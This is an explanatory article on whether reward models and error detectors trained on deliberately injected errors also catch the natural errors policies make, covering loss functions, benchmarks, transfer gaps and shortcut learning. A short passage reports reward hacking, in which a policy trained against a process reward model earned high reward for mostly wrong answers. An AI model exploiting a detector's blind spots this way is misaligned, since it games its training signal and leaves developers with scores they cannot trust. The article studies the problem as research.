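# Do Reward Models Trained on Synthetic Errors Catch the Errors Policies Make?

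## Reward models, error detectors and synthetic errors

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output. Developers of large language models use these scores in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are one kind of detector, which here means any model that judges whether an output contains an error. A detector needs labeled errors to learn from, and the cheapest way to get one is to deliberately introduce an error into a correct answer. It is unclear whether a detector trained on these synthetic errors will also catch the mistakes a policy makes while trying to do the task, or whether it will keep catching them after training has pushed the policy toward whatever scores well.

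An experiment on bug detection gives some reason to doubt that detectors trained on synthetic errors catch real ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a classifier to spot variable misuse, a bug in which the code uses one variable where another belongs. They made the training bugs by injecting random misuses into correct programs. The classifier was close to perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the injected bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, precision (the share of alarms that are right) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56%. When they also added a large amount of bug-free code, as in a real repository, only 3% of the alarms were right.

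### What a reward model learns from pairs

The usual training data for a reward model are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The label comes from a person or, increasingly, from another language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, maximum likelihood then gives the loss

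L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

averaged over all pairs. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model puts its chance of being the better one at 88%, and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with the order reversed by 2 points it is 2.13. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this loss as the standard recipe.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 points to every answer's score doesn't change the loss, so no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones. The formula also doesn't include the reason y⁺ is better, so any feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the error.

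Other detectors take different inputs or return something other than one score.

| Detector | Input | Training label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Prompt and whole answer | Which of two answers is better | One score |
| Outcome reward model | Prompt and whole answer | Whether the final answer is correct | At each token (a word or piece of one), the probability that the final answer is correct |
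| Process reward model (PRM) | Problem and a solution divided into steps | Whether each step is correct | A score for each step |
| Critic | Question and answer | Varies; often human ratings of critiques | A written account of what is wrong |

The difference between judging outcomes and judging steps matters more as problems get harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 3,400 model-written solutions to math problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. An outcome reward model learns to classify all of these flawed solutions as correct. A PRM should catch the faulty steps, but the term covers two kinds of model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025)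 distinguishes models that judge whether the current step is right from models that predict whether the solution will reach a correct answer. Many developers want a model of the first kind but derive their step labels from how likely the solution is to succeed.

Critics return prose. One example is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built at OpenAI and describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). It reads a question and an answer containing code, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. Its developers trained it on people's ratings of such critiques. Critics don't need special training, though. Zheng and colleagues used general language models as critics by prompting them to review each solution step by step.

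### Synthetic, natural and on-policy errors

A synthetic error is one that a person or program deliberately puts into a correct output, as when a script changes 17 × 6 = 102 to 17 × 6 = 112. If a student or a language model makes the same mistake while attempting the calculation, the error is natural. It is also on-policy if it comes from the current version of the policy being judged. The erroneous line may be identical in all three cases, but the errors arise differently, and therefore differ in what tends to surround them and how often they occur.

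Test sets divide along the same lines. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, a test of PRMs, by having the language model GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions into flawed ones, so its errors are synthetic. The errors in ProcessBench are natural because twelve open models made them while trying to solve the problems, but they are not on-policy for anyone training a different model. Even a fresh sample from the policy being trained goes out of date, because every training update changes the policy.

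A set of natural errors can also be unrepresentative. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had inserted and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. As they point out, a human rater had already caught each of the natural bugs. Such a set leaves out the errors that people overlook, which are the ones a detector would be most useful for.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the origin of an error can matter. The researchers inserted mistakes into worked solutions and trained small language models to announce and repair them. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, a Qwen model recognized 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the errors made by the same base model trained only on clean solutions.

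### Why developers make errors on purpose

The main reason to use synthetic errors despite these results is that whoever inserts an error knows where it is. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a verified chain of reasoning, insert an error at a chosen step and recompute everything after it. They therefore know the first invalid step without asking an annotator, and they control the type of error.

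Natural errors take more work to label than synthetic ones. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training and gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined when the first three disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Code is slow to review too. McAleese and colleagues' contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python, took about 50 minutes to write each critique. Knowing the bug in advance also makes it easier for a rater to tell whether a critique has found it.

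Some errors are also rare. He et al. cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. For *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) searched four years of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei for published corrections and found 234, of which 147 were usable as test cases. With word-replacement rules, they could generate tens of thousands of training examples. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes the same scarcity of labeled natural errors in machine translation, and the objection that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from those translation systems make.

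Labels assigned by inserting errors are sometimes wrong. Iwamoto and colleagues found that 30 of their altered test articles contained no factual error. Song and colleagues checked a tenth of PRMBench by hand and judged a little over 92% of the edits correct. That is tolerable for many purposes, but if a detector scores 95% on such a test, part of its score may come from matching wrong labels.

### How to score a detector

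Take a detector that reviews 1,000 answers, 100 of them flawed. It flags 80 answers, and 60 of the flagged ones really are flawed.

- Recall is the share of flawed answers that the detector flags: 60 / 100 = 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are flawed: 60 / 80 = 75%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on flawed answers and the accuracy on correct ones: (60% + 880 / 900) / 2 ≈ 79%.
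- The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of those two accuracies, 2ab / (a + b): a PRM with 53.1% on flawed solutions and 95.3% on correct ones gets 68.2%.

Plain accuracy would be 94% in this example, but a detector that never flags anything would get 90%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss, and its ProcessBench F1 would be zero. This F1 is a harmonic mean, chosen to penalize detectors that do well on one kind of solution and badly on the other. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) observes that, in practice, detectors tend to do worse on flawed solutions.

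To get credit for a flawed solution on ProcessBench, a detector must identify the first wrong step, not just reject the solution. The test stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are wrong, since valid algebra on a wrong value of x is, in a sense, still valid. A threshold converts a PRM's step scores into an answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, treats the first step scoring below 0.5 as the error, and treats the solution as correct if there is no such step. The ProcessBench F1 is not comparable to the usual F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

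Precision depends on how common errors are. A detector might find 60% of bugs and raise a false alarm on 1% of correct programs. If half the programs in a test are buggy, 98% of its alarms are right. With one buggy program per 2,000 correct ones, the same detector finds 0.6 bugs for every 20 false alarms, and its precision drops to about 3%. So the 3% precision that He and colleagues measured is not, by itself, evidence that the detector learned the wrong thing from synthetic bugs. The evidence for that is the earlier fall in recall, when they changed the kind of bug but kept the share of buggy programs the same.

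A detector's transfer gap is the difference between its performance on synthetic errors and on natural ones. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained models on corrupted news summaries and measured accuracy above 90% on held-out corruptions. On real machine-written summaries, balanced accuracy was about 75% for one news collection and between 51% and 54% for another. The same methods therefore had a gap of at least about 15 points on the first collection and close to 40 on the second.

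### Two questions, not one

Whether synthetic errors make good training data depends on whether a detector trained on them catches natural errors, above all on-policy ones, and whether it still does when developers optimize the policy against it.

Real errors were harder to detect than synthetic ones in one recent dataset but not in another. Iwamoto and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.4 six examples in its prompt and asked it to mark the wrong words in newspaper articles. Its F1 was 52.0% on synthetic errors and 16.9% on real ones. They had not trained GPT-5.4 on their synthetic word replacements, so the gap cannot come from learning their generator's patterns. The real errors were harder for it. When a detector trained on synthetic errors does worse on real ones, the gap may therefore partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Separating that from the effect of the training data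 requires a comparison with a detector that never trained on the synthetic errors. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of Java bugs, shows no such difference in difficulty. Shown a buggy and a correct version of the same code, GPT-5.5 picked out the buggy one in 98.2% of real pairs and 96.7% of synthetic pairs. Scores that high leave little room for a gap, but the weaker Llama 3.3 70B did not show one either, scoring 81.8% on real pairs and 82.9% on synthetic pairs. Choosing between two versions is much easier than reviewing code that may contain no bug.

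Showing that a detector transfers from synthetic errors to a policy's own errors would not show that it is reliable as a training reward. A test of transfer uses a fixed set of errors, whereas training changes which errors the policy makes and favors those the detector misses. On hard problems, most of the reward can go to flawed answers even before the policy has learned anything about the detector's weaknesses. If a detector catches 95% of flawed answers and passes every correct one, and 60 of a policy's 100 answers are correct, the detector passes 62, of which 2 are flawed. If only 1 of the 100 is correct, the same detector passes about 6, of which 5 are flawed.

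In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on competition problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. They did this with two open PRMs, and both times the reward rose to between 0.8 and 1.0 while true accuracy stayed between 0% and 4%. One of the two was the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released after it did well at finding natural errors on ProcessBench. The test was hard for the PRMs, because a policy that almost never solves a problem gives any detector few correct answers to reward. Still, a PRM that was good at finding other models' natural errors did not prevent this policy from earning high reward for wrong answers.

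## How synthetic errors are made and how they differ from real ones

The way synthetic errors are made affects what a detector learns from them. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens each and loses 3 boxes. How many pens remain? The table compares the correct solution with three flawed ones.

| Version | Working | Answer | What an arithmetic checker flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 × 8 = 96; 3 × 8 = 24; 96 − 24 = 72 | 72 | Nothing |
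| A rule changes 96 to 98 in the first line | 12 × 8 = 98; 3 × 8 = 24; 96 − 24 = 72 | 72 | The first line |
| The same change, with later lines recomputed | 12 × 8 = 98; 3 × 8 = 24; 98 − 24 = 74 | 74 | The first line |
| A natural misreading | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 3 = 93 | 93 | Nothing |

An arithmetic checker recalculates each line separately. It catches both altered solutions, because 12 × 8 is not 98. It misses the misreading, in which the solver subtracted 3 pens instead of 3 boxes and then calculated everything correctly. A checker that also tracked units would catch this error only if the 3 were labeled "boxes".

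In the altered solution without recomputing, the first line gives 98 but the last line uses 96, so a detector could find the error by comparing the numbers, without doing the multiplication. This solution also still ends on the right answer, so a label based on the final answer would mark it correct. Recomputing removes the contradiction and leaves only the false product to find.

### Who makes the errors

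Synthetic errors come from five kinds of producer, and each kind leaves different choices to the designer of the dataset.

| Producer | Who picks the place | Who picks the kind of error | Are later steps recomputed? | Who sets how often errors occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Chance, usually | The designer | Rarely | The designer |
| Symbolic engine | Chance or the program | The designer, within what the step allows | Yes | The designer |
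| Prompted language model | The model | The designer, in the prompt | Often, without a guarantee | The designer |
| Person | The person | The person, within instructions | If the person takes the trouble | Whoever commissions the work |
| Model trained to err | Chance or the model | The model | Often, by a model that continues from the error | The designer, or the training reward |

The simplest way to make synthetic errors is to apply fixed rules. For each correct function in their training set, He and colleagues drew a bug uniformly at random from all the possible ones. Wu and colleagues left 80% of their worked solutions clean and put one to four errors at random places in the rest. In multiplication problems, half of the errors on addition steps were missing or extra carries, and the others were cruder changes to the result, such as a replaced digit. Wu and colleagues chose these rules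 after looking at the mistakes that trained models made.

Some designers also copy the frequencies of errors from real data. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) inserts four kinds of mistake into English text and draws the sub-types of verb error at the rates found in real learners' writing. Those four kinds account for only 37–43% of the corrections in the collections of learner writing, so even a rule fitted to real frequencies can leave out most of real writers' mistakes.

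A symbolic engine works on a solution in formal notation, which lets it recompute everything after the altered step. The notation also limits which errors are possible. In Chi and Wang's method, the logical rule used at the chosen step determines which errors can be inserted there. If the rule is "exactly one of A and B is true", the error might be concluding that B is false because A is false. For most error types, the program then discards the example if the altered conclusion follows from the earlier steps anyway. Chi and Wang adjusted the shares of the error types to make them more equal, but 54% of the errors in the final 20,000 training examples are still confusions about "and", "or" and "exactly one of". They acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors language models make in open-ended reasoning.

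An engine can also help make errors that resemble the misreading in the pens problem. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 propose swapping one quantity in a reasoning step for another with the same unit, such as the initial velocity for the final velocity. A solver then recalculated the step's result. The altered step passes a check of its arithmetic and units but uses the wrong quantity.

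Designers can make synthetic errors by prompting a language model to write a particular type of error. For *Socratic-PRMBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o correct solutions, each with one of 20 error types, and asked it to rewrite the solution with an error of that type. The results average 8.7 steps, of which 3.0 are wrong. The error type largely determined where the error appeared. Mistakes in restating the problem first appear at step 1.5 on average, and mistakes in combining earlier results at step 7.2. The classification also determined how common each kind of error was. Most types have roughly 150 examples, so deduction errors make up 31% of the set mainly because they account for six of the 20 types. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether each solution looked plausible and contained the intended error. About 93% passed, but a check like this also removes errors that Gemini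 can't detect.

People can decide everything about an error, as OpenAI's contractors did when they inserted bugs for CriticGPT. Teachers do something similar when they write the wrong options for multiple-choice questions. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) uses 1,857 school math questions in which expert educators wrote the wrong options to match misconceptions a student might have. These options reflect the mistakes teachers expect but don't show how often students make them.

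Ross and Andreas also trained models to produce such errors without human examples. A language model proposes a wrong answer, such as 17 for the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The correct answer is 27, the largest number minus the smallest. Another model infers a misconception that would explain the wrong answer, in this case that the range is the largest number. A simulated student then works the problem under that misconception, and in one version of the method the example counts for more in training if the student also answers 17. The method raised the share of generated wrong answers that matched an expert's by 64.6%. This suggests that the generated errors resemble those teachers expect from students, which may differ from the errors policies make.

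Other projects train a model to make errors that a critic or repair agent can practice on. *SPC* (2025) fine-tunes a "sneaky generator" to turn correct steps into wrong ones. It accepts a pair of steps only if a solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one, which excludes errors from which a solver sometimes recovers. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a bug-injecting agent earns a reward that depends on how often another agent fixes its bugs, with a penalty when that rate is at either extreme. The difficulty of the bugs therefore follows the repair agent's skill. The project also reuses failed repairs as new bugs, and these are natural errors because the agent was trying to fix the code.

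### The mix of error types

Synthetic and natural errors can differ in four ways: in the mix of types, in the form an error takes within its type, in how well it fits its context, and in how common errors are overall. A difference in the mix alone can produce a large transfer gap. Suppose a detector catches 95% of type A errors, say wrong sums, and 30% of type B errors, say misreadings. On a synthetic test set that is 80% type A and 20% type B, its recall is

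0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%.

If a policy's own errors are 30% type A and 70% type B, recall falls to

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 30% = 49.5%.

The detector is exactly as good at each type of error as before. A test would show this if it reported recall for each type instead of a single average.

Rules that change numbers produce a different mix of errors from real solvers. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted by hand the errors in 583 wrong answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to problems from MATH, a standard test. They counted 230 errors of logic, 185 misunderstandings of the problem and 135 errors in arithmetic or algebra. Only 61 were plain numerical miscalculations, the type that the rule in the pens example imitates. The most common single type, with 77 cases, was misapplying a theorem, for instance where its conditions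 did not hold.

The mix of errors also varies between policies. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proofs, 43.6% of GPT-5.5's failures were errors of strategy, such as pursuing the wrong objective. For the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the share was 27.1%, and faulty reasoning along the way was more common. A detector that caught 30% of strategy errors and 95% of all others would catch 77% of the smaller model's failures but only 67% of GPT-5.5's.

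Training may also change the mix of errors, though the evidence is thin. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on grade-school problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They argue that this makes solutions more coherent from line to line without making them valid. If so, the errors that remain after training would look more like the misreading of the pens problem than like the false product. But the researchers measured coherence only in solutions with a correct final answer, and GPT-4o, which did the classification, matched human labels only 57.8% of the time.

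In code, bugs inserted on purpose differ in type from bugs made by accident. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, told a coding agent to insert bugs into existing projects. Most of these bugs were in bookkeeping and caching, or in code that changed data it should have copied first. They then told the agent to add a feature, and kept the cases in which it broke an existing test. These bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like bugs from human edits. Sonwane and colleagues call both kinds synthetic, but the second kind counts as natural here because the agent was trying to do the task. It is still a selected sample, since the agent had to keep changing the code until a test failed.

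Human mistakes may not be a good substitute for a model's. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that language models' coding errors cluster tightly, while people's are widely scattered. Test suites that catch most of the models' errors miss many more of the human ones.

### Form and fit with the context

Synthetic and real errors can differ even when they are of the same type. In He and colleagues' first comparison, recall fell on the real bugs, but the injected and real bugs were all variable misuses, so a different mix of types cannot explain the drop. One likely reason is that choosing the wrong variable at random can put a loop counter where a file name belongs, whereas a programmer is more likely to confuse two file names.

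Synthetic errors can differ from real ones in form even when the mix of error types is about right. The accidental bugs in *BugPilot* resembled human ones in type, but the changes that introduced them averaged 4,376 tokens across 4.2 files. For the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from GitHub issues, the averages were 394 tokens and 1.2 files. Much of the larger change must be the new feature rather than the bug, but a reviewer would have to read all of it.

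Synthetic and real errors can differ in how well they fit the rest of the solution. A rule that inserts an error leaves everything else as a competent solver wrote it, so the error may be the only part that doesn't fit. When a policy misunderstands a problem, the misunderstanding tends to shape everything it writes afterward, so the lines are consistent with one another.

In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed hardware designs that contained either a real bug written by a language model or a mutation, meaning a single changed operator in correct code. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutations (1.8%). The suggested explanation is that a mutation changes one visible token, whereas a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The real bugs and mutations were in the same designs but were not matched by type, so a different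 mix of bug types could account for part of the gap. Both miss rates are low, so the real bugs were harder for these reviewers than the mutations but still not hard.

Some natural errors are gaps in the reasoning, with no single wrong line. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes an olympiad problem on which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. On another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided its argument into cases and left one out. Human annotators caught both errors, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model used as the verifier, accepted both steps. Deleting a case from a correct proof might produce an error like these, but changing a number or a symbol will not.

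Carefully injected errors can look realistic, at least to some judges. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent insert bugs of specified types into six Java projects, and kept only the bugs that an existing test exposed. In blinded comparisons, two language models had difficulty telling the resulting changes from historical bugs. This is good evidence about how the changes look, but the comparison didn't test whether a detector trained on them would find the historical bugs.

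### How common errors are

Designers often make one flawed copy of each correct example, so half of the training data is flawed. The synthetic training set for variable misuse in He et al. contained 147,409 buggy functions and as many correct ones. Their training set from real repositories contained 626 buggy functions and 118,888 correct ones, so about one function in 190 was buggy.

If the detector from the calculation above raises a false alarm on 5% of correct cases, its precision depends heavily on the share of cases that are flawed.

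| Share of cases that are flawed | Precision on the synthetic mix (recall 82%) | Precision on the policy's mix (recall 49.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 94% | 91% |
| One fifth | 80% | 71% |
| One in 2,000 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

For example, if a fifth of 1,000 cases are flawed, the detector on the synthetic mix flags 164 of the 200 flawed cases and 40 of the 800 correct ones, so its precision is 164 / 204 ≈ 80%. When half of the cases are flawed, precision is nearly the same on both mixes even though recall drops by 32 points from one to the other, so precision alone on a balanced test would not show most of the damage. He and colleagues' detector also lost far more recall than precision on the balanced set of real bugs. When one case in 2,000 is flawed, nearly every alarm is false on either mix. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs, so a false alarm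 rate of 5% is not especially high.

A wrong base rate is the easiest of the four differences to correct, if the true rate is known. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is flawed are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Suppose a well-calibrated detector, trained on data that are half flawed, gives a case a 90% chance of being flawed. Those odds are 9 to 1, and the prior odds in training were 1 to 1, so the evidence contributes a factor of 9. Where one case in 2,000 is flawed, the prior odds are 1 to 1,999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 1,999, or a chance of about 0.45%. This correction can't separate a misreading from a correct solution if the detector gives both the same score.

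### What learning theory promises

A standard result in learning theory covers models that learn in one setting and work in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source domain S, which has plenty of labeled examples, and a target domain T, which has few or none. Here S would be correct answers mixed with synthetic errors, and T would be correct answers mixed with natural errors. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of cases that a classifier h gets wrong in each domain, and let H be the set of classifiers under consideration. Then for every h in H,

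ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

A classifier's error on the target, T, is at most its error on the source, S, plus two terms. The first, ½ d_HΔH, measures the divergence between the domains. It is the largest difference between S and T in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. The second, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* in H achieves on both domains. When researchers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

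h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate is higher on the target than on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH, and they disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_T(h*) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), where the two h* terms sum to λ.

Suppose half of the cases in each domain are correct answers, and these are the same in both. Suppose also that a detector flags every synthetic error but no natural errors or correct answers, so its source error is zero. If H also contains a perfect detector, λ is zero. The two detectors agree on the source but disagree on every natural error, which is half of the target. The divergence term is therefore 50%, and the bound allows a target error of up to 50%, which is the error this detector makes.

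The bound is only an upper limit, so a detector may still do well on natural errors even when the divergence is large. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from unlabeled examples by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The blinded comparison in *WitnessGym* is an informal version of this, with untrained judges. Estimating λ, however, requires labeled natural errors, which developers who rely on synthetic errors lack. And λ may be large. Chi and Wang treat a valid step that repeats an earlier conclusion as an error, but someone checking a policy's solutions might accept it. If similar steps are labeled differently in the two domains, no classifier can do well on both.

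A low upper bound on a detector's error in the target domain doesn't guarantee useful recall. If one target case in 2,000 is flawed, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.05% but catches no flaws. Making a detector's outputs look alike in the synthetic and target domains isn't enough either. If half of the synthetic cases are flawed, a detector that classifies them perfectly flags half of them. If it also flags half of the target cases, at least 49.95% of all target cases are false alarms.

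Finally, the bound applies to one fixed target distribution, but a policy's outputs change during training. A divergence measured before training therefore provides little information about the trained policy.

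## What models learn from minimally edited examples

A bound on a detector's error doesn't show which features the detector relies on. Much of the evidence about that comes from an older task, natural language inference (NLI). A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). To build the largest datasets, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and a label and asked them to write a matching hypothesis. People who insert errors also start from a label, "flawed", and write something to fit it.

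### Clues in the wording

For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, workers saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that used only the hypotheses, not the captions. It labeled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

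The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added a word like "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they added a reason or a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged these habits. Their sample answers for a premise about two dogs running through a field were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral. A shortcut is a surface cue like these that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label right.

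Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word goes with a label by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ].

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions but 80% of hypotheses containing "nobody" are, the ratio of those two rates is 2.4 and the PMI, its natural log, is 0.88. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero. Even the strongest clue words were infrequent, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues. One was length, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

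Models that did read the premises also seem to have used these clues. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the premise-blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, though some of the rest may be harder. Deleting the easy pairs to remove these clues can create new ones. If a designer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue for those labels.

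Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their model, which saw only the hypothesis, beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them. On one it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for a model that read both sentences. It did no better than the baseline on a dataset of pronoun puzzles, in which each hypothesis repeats a sentence with the pronoun replaced by the right noun or the wrong one. For "People raise dogs because they are obedient", one version has "dogs are obedient" and the other has "people are obedient". The two versions are so similar that their wording offers few clues, though the dataset's small size (3,400 pairs) may also have contributed to the result.

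Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached high accuracy on datasets written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models tend to produce similar clues.

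Researchers have tried to keep models from relying on the clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that cannot see the premise identifies the examples with the strongest clues, and training then gives those examples less weight. Removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points, but SNLI accuracy is a poor measure of the benefit because the test set contains the same clues as the training set.

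### HANS

Some shortcuts depend on both sentences, so a premise-blind classifier can't reveal them. One is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which tests whether models have learned this rule or two narrower versions of it. HANS contains 30,000 template-generated pairs, and the rules give the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second.

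McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI on HANS, and all four answered "entailment" almost every time. On pairs where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but 0% on pairs whose second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so they weren't following the rule.

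The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut by adding 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, but they might have memorized the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some types of example from training. BERT still handled withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was "entailment". Its training data included many passives with the opposite label, so it had probably learned a new shortcut, that passives are never entailment.

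### Contrast sets

HANS tests for shortcuts that researchers already suspect. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposed a more general test. An expert takes an example from an existing test set and makes a small, meaningful edit that usually changes the correct label. The edit leaves most of the original's shortcuts in place, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its answer. The edited versions of one original form a contrast set.

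The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. They listed the abilities each dataset was supposed to test and edited with those in mind. For a reading comprehension dataset, they changed "shortest" to "longest", added reasoning steps or altered dates so that two events swapped order. They did not look for edits that would fool a particular model, because the edited set would then reflect that model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

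Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited example right. If each set contains one original and one edited example with opposite labels, a model that ignores the edit gives the same answer to both, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero.

| Dataset | Task | Original test score | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
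|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of movie reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | What a prepositional phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The last row shows what we learn from consistency, which is how often a model gets both versions of an example right. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" modifies "demanded". If the parser's success on the two versions were independent, it would get both right about 30% of the time. It got both right only 17.3% of the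 time, so it often gave the same answer to both.

The edited examples were not much harder for people. On movie reviews, the researchers scored 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edited versions written by colleagues. The largest drop in human scores across the four datasets they checked was 6.8 points, on a dataset where the model's score fell 15.1 points.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets to test models. They kept such examples out of the training data because models could learn new simple rules from them that work on the test. They also warn that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near an example but can't confirm that it is right, because editors can't cover every possible change.

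### Training on edited pairs

Counterfactual augmentation trains models on edited examples. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive movie reviews into negative ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes. The researchers then trained classifiers on the original reviews, the edited ones or both.

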